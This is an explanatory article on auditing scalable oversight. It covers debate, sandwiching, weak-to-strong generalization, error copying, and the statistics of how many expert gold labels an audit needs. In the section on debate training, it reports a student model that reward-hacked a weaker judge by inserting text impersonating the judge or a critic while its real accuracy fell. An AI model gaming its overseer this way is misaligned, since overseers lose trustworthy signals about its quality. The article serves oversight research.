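# How many expert-verified labels are needed to audit scalable oversight

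## Why a supervised model needs an independent answer key

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The problem arises because developers train language models largely on judgments. A person, or another model standing in for a person, grades an answer, and training then makes highly graded answers more likely. This works as long as the grader can tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes several degrees of difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and they can judge others that they cannot do, such as a backflip performed by a robot. But an answer may also contain a flaw too subtle for the grader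 to find, and the grade then no longer tracks quality.

Here, the *student* is the stronger model, and the *supervisor* is the weaker person, model or human-plus-model procedure whose judgments train or grade it.

Several methods try to help a supervisor judge work that it could not check alone. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and the supervisor picks the winner. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge needs to settle only the last point. In critique, a model points out flaws in an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that such critiques helped people catch flaws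 in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones that the supervisor can handle. This is the idea behind "iterated amplification", which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for a single answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people deciding whether to accept what a deployed model tells them are usually in the consultancy setting too. A related approach, weak-to-strong generalization, trains a student model directly on the supervisor's labels to see whether it becomes more accurate than those labels.

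Whether these methods work depends on who is judging and what they are judging. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone on reading tasks where the debaters had information the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. In one setting with models as judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was just short of statistical significance. Nobody could have predicted that split from the rules of the debate, and finding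 it required an answer key that did not come from the judges.

### When the supervisor's answers are the key

Suppose there is no such key, and the supervisor's own answers have to serve as one. A small example, which returns in later sections, shows what goes wrong. A supervisor and a student answer the same large pool of yes/no questions, with these results:

| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
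|---|---|---|
| **Student right** | 65% | 10% |
| **Student wrong** | 5% | 20% |

The student is right on 75% of the questions and the supervisor on 70%, so the student is five percentage points better. But nobody can measure this without an answer key, and the supervisor can only compare the student's answers with its own. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same answer, so the two match on the 20% of questions where both are wrong as well as the 65% where both are right, for a total of 85%. The student therefore loses 15 points, ten of them for questions that it got right and the supervisor got wrong. It also gets full credit for the 20% of questions that both got wrong.

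A student with no errors would score 70% with this supervisor, while a student that reproduced all of the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would score 100%. Training on these marks would therefore push a model towards copying the supervisor rather than answering correctly. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) make the same point in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. If a judge forms a view independently and then scores an agent on agreement with it, the agent does best by arguing for whatever the judge already believes.

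A real supervisor may notice its own mistake when shown a good argument and raise the mark, and debate and critique are designed to make this happen. But a supervisor that is open to good arguments may also be open to bad ones, and training will favor whichever kind is easier to produce.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging whether each solution was correct. The judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own, and the student soon overtook it. In the version where the judge saw only the student's solution, the student's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. Among other tricks, the student had learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic,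 which appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A team that saw only the reward curve would have thought the run was going well. The researchers could detect the failure because they had a reference answer for every problem and, in the main runs, used those answers only for measurement. Adding a trained critic to challenge each solution raised peak accuracy to nearly 75% and kept accuracy close to that peak for much longer, but this finding also depends on the reference answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues observe that without reference answers, a developer cannot tell when the cheating starts or which saved version of the model to keep.

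*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. The remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest, so another round of the same review is poor evidence that they are gone.

The developer can fix this by getting some answers from a source other than the supervisor. A *gold label* is an answer verified by a process more trustworthy than the supervisor, usually review by experts with time and tools. The *audit set* consists of the items with gold labels that the developer keeps out of training and uses to check the student against the supervisor.

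### Sandwiching

Gold labels entered research on scalable oversight through sandwiching, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model using the oversight method under study, without help from experts or anything experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check the result. In an example that Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra, people with no medical training would try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text.

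The non-experts must work without expert help because they stand in for people who will supervise systems that no expert can check. They have to decide for themselves when their method is good enough. Experts then check whether that judgment was justified, which won't be possible for the future supervisors.

Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind, in a relaxed form. They hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI, five for each of two multiple-choice tasks. One task used MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. Participants answered 100 questions with a chat model's help and another 100 without it.

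| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People talking to an unreliable model thus did better than either could alone. The experiment had weaknesses, most of which the researchers listed themselves. No experts took part, because the benchmarks' existing answer keys replaced them. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they didn't have to work out for themselves whether their method worked, which is the hardest part of the job. The researchers also excluded one person from each of the two groups of five. These two scored 84% and 89% unaided, well above the model, so the model's ability did not fall between theirs and the experts'.

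Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. Part of the original gain could have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That approach helps only while people know things that the model does not. In a new study, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people specialised questions on law, medicine and the grammar of the constructed language Lojban. Participants were right 71% of the time with the model's help, while the model's own initial answers were right 75% of the time. The overseers would therefore have done better by accepting every initial answer, which their final judgments alone could not have shown.

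### Answers that are hidden and answers that cost money

Most later experiments have also used ready-made answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) chose programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles so that they could audit the judge's verdicts. Test cases determine whether a program works, and a puzzle submission must match a hidden grid exactly. Carro and colleagues wrote their own key, 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still compares against experts, defining the effect of an oversight method by the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve. For research tasks without clear marking criteria, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed projects whose results appeared after the model's training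 data ends.

In all of this work the answers exist before the experiment starts. The researchers hide them from the student and the supervisor, and can then score hundreds or thousands of items with almost no extra work. This is a sensible way to study oversight methods, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that a method which does well in such tests may do well only in domains where ground truth is available.

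In deployment, a company has no ready-made answer key. If it already had correct answers to the questions it puts to a model, it could train on them directly and would not need a weaker supervisor. An expert has to spend time producing each gold label, and the label may still be wrong. Companies also have little practical experience to draw on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

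Because labels cost money, it is tempting to let a model supply them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues against this practice but openly reports using it, explaining that the alternative was to have no benchmark. The study needed reference scores for the quality of code in 54 directories, and human scores covered only 15. For the other 39, the researchers tuned a strong model until its scores came within 0.3 of the human scores on average, then used its output as ground truth. For most of that benchmark, a high score therefore means agreement with a model, which is the circularity that gold labels are supposed to prevent.

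### Four statistical terms

An audit set that costs money will be small, so estimates based on it will be uncertain. Four ideas from statistics describe how uncertain they are.

*Sampling error* is the difference between a figure measured on a random sample and the true figure for the whole pool. The student in the running example answers 75% of all questions correctly. If experts label 100 questions drawn at random, the student might get 71 right, or 80. In about three out of ten such samples, the measured accuracy will be off by more than four points. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

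A *confidence interval* turns this into a range. If we drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The 71% that Recchia and colleagues measured has a 95% interval of 68% to 74%. The model's 75% lies outside that interval, so they could conclude that their participants did worse than the model and were not just unlucky. The interval accounts only for chance in the sampling. If the labels are systematically wrong, the interval will be narrow but in the wrong place.

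*Power* is the probability that a study of a given size will detect a difference of a given size, if the difference is real. Researchers calculate it before collecting data. Recchia and colleagues chose 192 participants because that gave them an 85% chance of detecting a small effect. Power matters most when a study finds no clear difference. An audit with low power will often find none between student and supervisor even when the student is better, and a reader may take this as evidence that the two are equal.

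A *paired comparison* scores both parties on the same items. Bowman and colleagues instead tested people with and without the model on separate samples of 100 questions, one of which may have been easier. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy on the same questions, which removes that source of noise.

In the running example, if the student and the supervisor answer separate random samples of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies (its typical sampling error) is about 6.3 points. If both answer the same 100 questions, it falls to about 3.8 points with half as many gold labels, because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Even so, a typical result from those 100 labels would be a five-point lead for the student with a 95% interval from roughly −2.5 to 12.5 points, which leaves open whether the student has surpassed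 its supervisor.

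## Deciding what to measure: surpassing the supervisor or copying it

An audit should measure whether the student answers more questions correctly than its supervisor and whether training has passed the supervisor's mistakes on to it. Both can be true. In the running example, the student's accuracy is five percentage points higher than the supervisor's, but the student still gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor on a fifth of all questions.

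The table below gives the four possible outcomes for a question, first in the running example and then with the student and supervisor swapped.

| | Running example | Mirror case |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65% | 65% |
| Only the student right | 10% | 5% |
| Only the supervisor right | 5% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Gain | +5 points | −5 points |

The *gain* is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, both scored on gold labels. Questions that both get right cancel out, which leaves 10 − 5 = 5 percentage points. *Agreement* is the share of questions on which the two give the same answer, and the *disagreement rate* is the remaining 15%. A developer can measure agreement and disagreement without gold labels.

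To look for copying, we need the student's error rate on the questions the supervisor gets wrong. The supervisor is wrong on 30% of the pool, and the student is also wrong on 20% of the pool within that group, so its error rate there is 67%. On the 70% of the pool where the supervisor is right, the student is wrong on 5% of the pool, an error rate of only 7%.

On a yes/no question, every disagreement has exactly one winner. Let *d* be the disagreement rate and *q* the share of disagreements that the student wins. The student alone is right on *qd* of the questions and the supervisor alone on (1 − *q*)*d*, so

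gain = *qd* − (1 − *q*)*d* = *d* × (2*q* − 1).

In the running example, *d* is 15% and *q* is two thirds, so the gain is 15% × 1/3, or five points. In the mirror case, *q* is one third and the gain is minus five points. The two sets of answers agree 85% of the time in both cases. The agreement rate alone shows that the gain is at most 15 points in either direction, but its sign depends on whether *q* is above one half, and finding *q* requires gold labels.

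With more than two possible answers, the student and the supervisor can disagree and both be wrong. The gain is then *d* times the difference between the share of disagreements in which the student is right and the share in which the supervisor is right.

### The 2023 experiments

The best-known measurements of this kind come from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they used small language models to supervise large ones, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those labels, including the incorrect ones. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers and called its accuracy the ceiling.

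The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. The tasks were 22 language datasets converted to yes/no questions, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modeling (predicting which of several chatbot responses people prefer).

To compare results across tasks, the team defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

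PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but sometimes exceeded 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. In reward modeling, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. This last result is the most worrying for oversight because developers use reward models to turn human judgments into a training signal.

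One method improved on plain training by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Burns and colleagues also found that agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The two can agree on a correct answer only when the supervisor is correct, so any agreement beyond the supervisor's accuracy must be on wrong answers. In the running example, 85% agreement with a supervisor that is 70% accurate implies that both are wrong on at least 15% of questions, and the true figure is 20%. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did, which surprised the researchers, since a larger model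 has more capacity to fit those errors.

The errors tended to appear late in training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall before it had gone through the training data once. Compared with training to the end, stopping at the best point according to gold labels added about 5 percentage points of PGR in reward modeling and about 15 on the language tasks. Stopping based on the supervisor's labels gained only about 5 of those 15 points on the language tasks.

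The researchers called this use of gold labels cheating because their experiment was meant to represent a situation in which nobody has any. A developer with an audit set could use its labels this way. However, scoring the chosen model on the same labels used to pick its stopping point will tend to overstate its performance, as the team acknowledged about its own best scores.

### Will more capable students copy more?

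Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic. Their student models had never learned to imitate small language models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Reproducing a human supervisor's errors might be easy for such a model.

They tested an extreme version of this by adding the supervisor's answer to every question. Copying then took no skill, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05.

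Another set of experiments held the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed which ones were wrong. When the errors were random, the student had no pattern to learn from them, and with enough data it became much more accurate than its labels. When the errors fell on the longest questions, the student quickly learned to repeat them. Two supervisors with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different students.

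*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Larger students copied less in the 2023 experiments, but a capable student and a capable supervisor may therefore share more errors before any training.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained Qwen-14B, an open model, on labels from the much smaller GPT-2. Plain training gave a PGR of 46% on science questions (SciQ) but only 4% on yes/no reading questions (BoolQ). When they added the confidence term that had worked well in 2023, the student did worse than its supervisor on BoolQ, with a PGR of −11%.

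One way to reduce copying is to remove the supervisor's errors before training. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (*Trust Functions*, 2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each of its labels was correct, and kept only the labels rated most likely to be correct. On general-knowledge questions, students trained on these labels were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on gold labels in five of eight pairings, and better in one. The network also needs gold labels for its own training, but these can come from a different dataset in the same format.

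The student's pretraining also matters. In reinforcement learning experiments, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models, which had strong pretraining in mathematics and science, generalized from weak supervision in those subjects, while Llama models did not. The Llama model's reward on mathematics rose quickly, but it had memorized many of its correct answers, and its written reasoning did not support them. An audit that scores only final answers on familiar questions would count these answers as successes.

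None of these experiments tested whether models copy people's errors more readily than they copy other models' errors, so the 2023 warning still stands.

### Copied errors and hard questions

A student and its supervisor may give the same wrong answer because the question is too hard for both, so a shared error doesn't by itself show that one learned it from the other.

Suppose a quarter of the questions in the running example involve a popular misconception. A student that had never seen the supervisor's labels might get all of these wrong, and the supervisor might get 80% of them wrong. If the supervisor also got another 10% of all questions wrong, and the student got those right, the results would match the table at the start of this section. The student's 67% error rate on the questions the supervisor got wrong would then have nothing to do with copying.

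The questions would have to be misleading, though, not just difficult. If a question is so hard that both parties guess, each still has an even chance of being right. If they guess independently, the supervisor will share at most half of the student's errors. The student is wrong on 25% of questions, so guessing can explain at most 12.5 of the 20 percentage points on which both are wrong. The rest must come from questions that mislead both or from copying.

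To separate these explanations, the auditor needs a comparison model: the same starting model, trained in the same way, but never on the supervisor's labels. If it makes the same mistakes as the student, the questions are probably to blame. Suppose the comparison model in the running example gives these results:

| Error rate | Where the supervisor is wrong | Where the supervisor is right |
|---|---|---|
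| Student | 67% | 7% |
| Comparison model | 40% | 7% |

The student does worse than the comparison model only where the supervisor is wrong. If it had merely learned the task less well, it would probably make extra errors in both columns. The difference between 67% and 40% amounts to 8% of all questions. This is the estimate of *copied errors*, where the student gives the supervisor's wrong answer because it learned to. The student and supervisor are both wrong on another 12% of questions, which the student would probably have gotten wrong anyway.

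Two training runs rarely produce exactly the same answers, so part of any such difference may be chance. Training a second comparison model would show how much two models differ when neither has seen the supervisor's labels.

Goel and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on 15 language tasks with 12 pairs of models, using a copy of the strong model trained on gold labels. On test questions that the gold-trained model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's mistake the other 28.1%. On questions that the gold-trained model got wrong and the supervisor got right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Students thus appear to pick up some of the supervisor's real knowledge along with its errors. Goel and colleagues attribute all of that 42.2% to the supervisor, which seems too strong, since a second model trained on gold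 labels would also get some of those questions right by chance.

A developer with few gold labels may not be able to train a comparison model on them, but could instead prompt the original model with a handful of correct examples. Burns and colleagues found that, on many tasks, prompting their largest models with five examples was competitive with training them. Comparing against a prompted model is less exact, because any difference could also come from the training itself.

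### Correcting for chance

Even two unrelated models will agree fairly often if both are accurate. *Error consistency*, a measure that Goel and colleagues take from earlier research on image recognition, corrects for this. It compares the observed overlap, meaning the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, with the overlap expected from two models of the same accuracy whose errors are independent:

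error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means that the two always succeed and fail together. In the running example, the expected overlap is 0.75 × 0.70 (both are right) plus 0.25 × 0.30 (both are wrong), or 60%. The observed overlap is 85%, so error consistency is (0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.63. Calculating it requires both accuracies, and therefore gold labels.

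Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as a match, even if they differ. To fix this, Goel and colleagues developed a version called CAPA, which counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option. On yes/no tasks without those probabilities, the two measures are identical.

Using CAPA to measure how similar two models' errors are, the researchers found that students gained more from a supervisor's labels on tasks where the two had made less similar errors beforehand. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. It shrank to −0.35 once they controlled for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor, so much of the raw relationship reflects that difference.

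They also found that models acting as judges favor models that make mistakes similar to theirs. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% to 41%). A model that tends to make the same mistakes as the supervisor may therefore be a poor choice for checking the student.

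High error consistency still doesn't prove copying, because misleading questions raise it too. With the error rates above, the comparison model agrees with the supervisor on 77% of questions, against 63% expected by chance, which gives an error consistency of 0.38. The student has an error consistency of 0.63, and its large excess over the comparison model suggests copying.

### When PGR becomes unstable

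If the comparison model in the running example was trained on gold labels, its 83% accuracy is also the ceiling for PGR. The student has then recovered 5 of a possible 13 points, or 38%.

Dividing by 13 points magnifies small errors in the gain. If the true gain is five points but a sample gives an estimate of two or eight, PGR comes out at 15% or 62%, even if the 13-point gap is known exactly. With a ceiling of 76%, the gap would be only six points, and the same two estimates would give 33% and 133%. In practice the gap is also an estimate, and an error in the supervisor's measured accuracy affects both the numerator and the denominator.

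In one comparison by Lang and colleagues, the supervisor scored 83.8% on SciQ and the ceiling model scored 93.4%. With a gap of only 9.6 points, each point of student accuracy was worth more than 10 points of PGR. Plain training reached 88.1%, a PGR of 45%, and their own method reached 90.6%, a PGR of 71%. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about one point.

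Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a figure called recovery, which resembles PGR but sets zero at the student's accuracy before training instead of the supervisor's accuracy. The difference matters when the student starts out ahead. One student scored 65.1% before training and its supervisor 43.1%, so a recovery of zero already meant a lead of 22 points. Another student reached a recovery of 114% by scoring 50.5%, compared with 49.6% for training on gold labels. This lead of 0.9 points produced such a high recovery because the gap in the denominator was only 6.5 points. The researchers sensibly added paired significance tests.

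A PGR above 100% is not necessarily a mistake, because the ceiling is not a true upper limit. Goel and colleagues estimated that a student combining all the knowledge of the supervisor and the gold-trained model would average 89.2% on their tasks, compared with 86.3% for the gold-trained model.

PGR is useful for comparing training methods across tasks when correct answers are plentiful. For an audit, the gain in percentage points and the four outcomes behind it are more useful, because they do not require a ceiling and they show how many questions the result depends on.

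### Can disagreement predict the gain?

Gold labels would matter less if the disagreement between student and supervisor showed how much the student had improved. Under certain conditions it does. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared distance from the correct value. They call the student's error on the supervisor's labels the *misfit*, and they proved that

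student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, the amount by which the student fails to fit its labels. For example, if the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

In the proof, each possible way of answering the task is a point in space. The student can reach only some of these points, and training moves it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. If the reachable set contains the truth and is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. Informally, the student can express the truth, so any part of the supervisor's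 labels that it cannot express must be error.

In experiments with synthetic data and with predictions of molecular properties such as solubility, the gain closely matched the misfit. The researchers then swapped the roles, training the model with the better internal representation of the data to teach the one with the worse representation. The misfit now matched the student's *loss* in accuracy. The same happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data, because the larger model then learned a worse representation than the smaller one. A given misfit can therefore mean improvement or decline, depending on which model has the better representation, and the audit is meant to find that out.

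The theorem does not cover yes/no answers, and applying it to the running example gives a false bound. With answers coded as 0 and 1, the misfit is the disagreement rate of 15%. The supervisor's error is 30%, so the theorem would put the student's error at 15% or less, but it is 25%. A gain equal to the disagreement rate would require the student to be right in every disagreement (*q* = 1), and here it is right in only two thirds of them. The theorem's assumptions fail because a set of strict yes/no rules is not convex, and because the student may be unable to represent the correct answers.

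Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification by working with predicted probabilities. Their version needs an unusual training objective and a student that averages many output layers. It guarantees an improvement in cross-entropy, a measure of how well the probabilities fit the truth, but not in accuracy. On real language and image datasets, students with more misfit tended to gain more, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. One important reason was that the students could not represent the truth exactly, and made errors even when trained on correct labels. Misfit and gain matched more closely when the researchers scored everything against the best gold-trained student instead of the truth.

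*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three assumptions common in other explanations of the gain: the student has more capacity than the supervisor, its training has stronger or different regularization, or training stops before it has fully absorbed the supervisor's errors. A developer who sees only the two models' answers cannot tell which, if any, applies.

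Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that for some tasks no amount of unlabeled data can reveal whether the gain is positive or negative. For a student that finds the closest fit it can express, they split the gain into a benefit from the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot express and a loss from the part of the truth that it cannot express. The loss is zero if the student can represent the truth, and the formula then reduces to the misfit result.

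They also construct two worlds that look the same without gold labels. Each input consists of three coin tosses, *u*, *z* and *v*, each worth +1 or −1, and the student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. The supervisor's answer is always 2*u* + *z* + *v*, so the student learns 2*u* + *z*. In the first world the correct answer is *u*/2 + *v*. The supervisor was right to include *v*, so the student's squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's. In the second world the correct answer is −*u*/2 − *v*. The supervisor gave *v* the wrong sign, so the student's squared error is 3 lower.

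The inputs, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only these will get the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time in one of them. Gold labels reveal the sign, and Li and Cai show that the number needed depends partly on how far the gain is from zero.

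## Counting the labels for a random sample

The number of gold labels needed to measure a gain depends mainly on how large the gain is and how often the student and supervisor disagree. If both answer the same randomly drawn questions, a standard approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − Δ²) / Δ²,

where *d* is the disagreement rate and Δ is the gain, both written as fractions. In the running example *d* is 0.15 and Δ is 0.05, which gives 463 labels.

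This follows from scoring each question +1 if only the student is right, −1 if only the supervisor is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gain, Δ. Squaring turns every −1 into +1, so the average squared score is *d*. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, or *d* − Δ², so the standard error of the measured gain is the square root of (*d* − Δ²)/n.

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set the significance threshold and the statistical power. By convention, a measured gain counts as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true gain of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because the measured gain falls below the true one about as often as above it. A true gain 0.84 standard errors larger would pass 80% of the time, which is the conventional level of power. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the count rises to about 620.

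With 463 labels, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a typical result would be a five-point lead with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 8.5 points. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) checked the formula on three pairs of models from a public leaderboard. For each pair, Kotawala drew 1,000 random samples of the size the formula gives, and the test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of them.

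On a yes/no task, the developer can count *d* before paying for any labels. When a task has more than two possible answers, *d* in the formula is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two answers being compared is right. That share cannot exceed the disagreement rate, so planning with the disagreement rate errs toward too many labels. The gain is unknown in advance, so the developer has to choose the smallest gain worth detecting. The table shows the number of labels needed for 80% power.

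| Disagreement rate | Gain of 2 points | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 973 | 149 | – | – |
| 10% | 1,953 | 306 | 71 | – |
| 15% | 2,933 | 463 | 110 | – |
| 20% | 3,913 | 620 | 149 | 32 |
| 30% | 5,873 | 933 | 228 | 51 |
| 40% | 7,833 | 1,247 | 306 | 71 |

Dashes mark impossible cases, since the gain cannot exceed the disagreement rate. The smallest counts are rough because the formula's approximation is poor when there are few disagreements.

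Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. More disagreement also raises it, even though questions that both get right or both get wrong don't show who is better. If the gain stays at five points while disagreement rises from 10% to 30%, the share of disagreements that the student wins falls from 75% to 58%, which is harder to tell from an even split.

If the student and supervisor answered separate random samples, each would need about 1,250 labelled questions, or 2,500 in total. Kotawala compared the two designs on 40 pairs of models and found that the paired formula required a median of 2.15 times fewer questions.

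Common power calculators assume separate samples, and adjusting their output by hand is risky. In Kotawala's example, two models score 65% and 60%, and their results have a correlation of 0.30. A paired comparison needs 1,028 questions. Three widely used formulas and tools give 736 for each model, and multiplying that by one minus the correlation to account for pairing gives 515. An audit with 515 questions would have only about 50% power.

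With 200 labels, the power to detect the student's five-point lead is only about 45%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) warns that "no significant difference" in a paired comparison of that size establishes very little. Even much larger test sets can be too small to detect small gains reliably. On benchmarks of up to 10,042 questions, Kotawala found too few questions for 80% power in all seven pairs of models within two points of each other, but enough in all 23 pairs more than five points apart.

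These counts apply when the developer fixes the number of labels in advance and uses only gold labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) adapts the same kind of formula to samples that also include machine judgments.

### Labels for detecting copied errors

A copied error can occur only where the supervisor is wrong, so the questions it gets right provide no information about copying. The supervisor in the running example is wrong 30% of the time, so collecting 100 of its errors takes about 333 random labels. If it were wrong only 5% of the time, collecting 100 errors would take about 2,000 labels.

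With a hundred supervisor errors, the 95% interval for the student's 67% error rate on these questions would be roughly 57% to 76%. To tell whether the student copied those errors or was misled by the questions themselves, the auditor has to compare it with a model that never saw the supervisor's labels. The paired formula also works for this comparison if the other model replaces the supervisor and only the questions the supervisor got wrong are counted.

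In the running example, the comparison model is wrong on 40% of the supervisor's errors, 27 percentage points less than the student. Suppose that exactly one of the two models is right on 40% of these questions. The formula then gives 37 supervisor errors, which would take about 125 random labels to find. The 463 labels needed for the gain would contain about 139 supervisor errors, so one audit could be enough for both measurements.

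Weaker copying takes many more labels to detect. If it raised the student's error rate on these questions from 40% to only 50%, the auditor would need 306 supervisor errors. Finding that many would take about 1,020 random labels with this supervisor and more than 6,000 with one that is wrong 5% of the time. Having the experts label questions the supervisor is likely to get wrong could lower these counts.

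This check requires more labels when the supervisor is more accurate, but the student also has fewer errors to copy. If the supervisor is wrong on 5% of questions, at most 5% of the student's answers can be copied errors. Whether the developer can ignore those errors depends on how much harm they do.

### Rare but serious errors

Some errors matter even when they are rare, such as a dangerous drug dose in otherwise sound medical advice. Suppose experts check *n* random answers from the student and find no serious errors. If the true rate of such errors is *r*, the probability of finding none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *r* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 labels, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

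*SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records meet a given criterion, uses the same rule at 90% confidence, where the constant is 2.3 instead of 3. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), on evaluating AI systems, gives exact 95% upper limits of 13.9% for no events in 20 trials and 5.4% for none in 54. The rule of three gives slightly more cautious limits of 15% and 5.6%.

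A student has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, half the limit, a sample of 300 will contain at least one 78% of the time. One error raises the upper bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 labels. A developer who wants to allow for one error should plan for about 475 labels from the start, because adding labels after a failed attempt raises the risk of a false pass above 5%.

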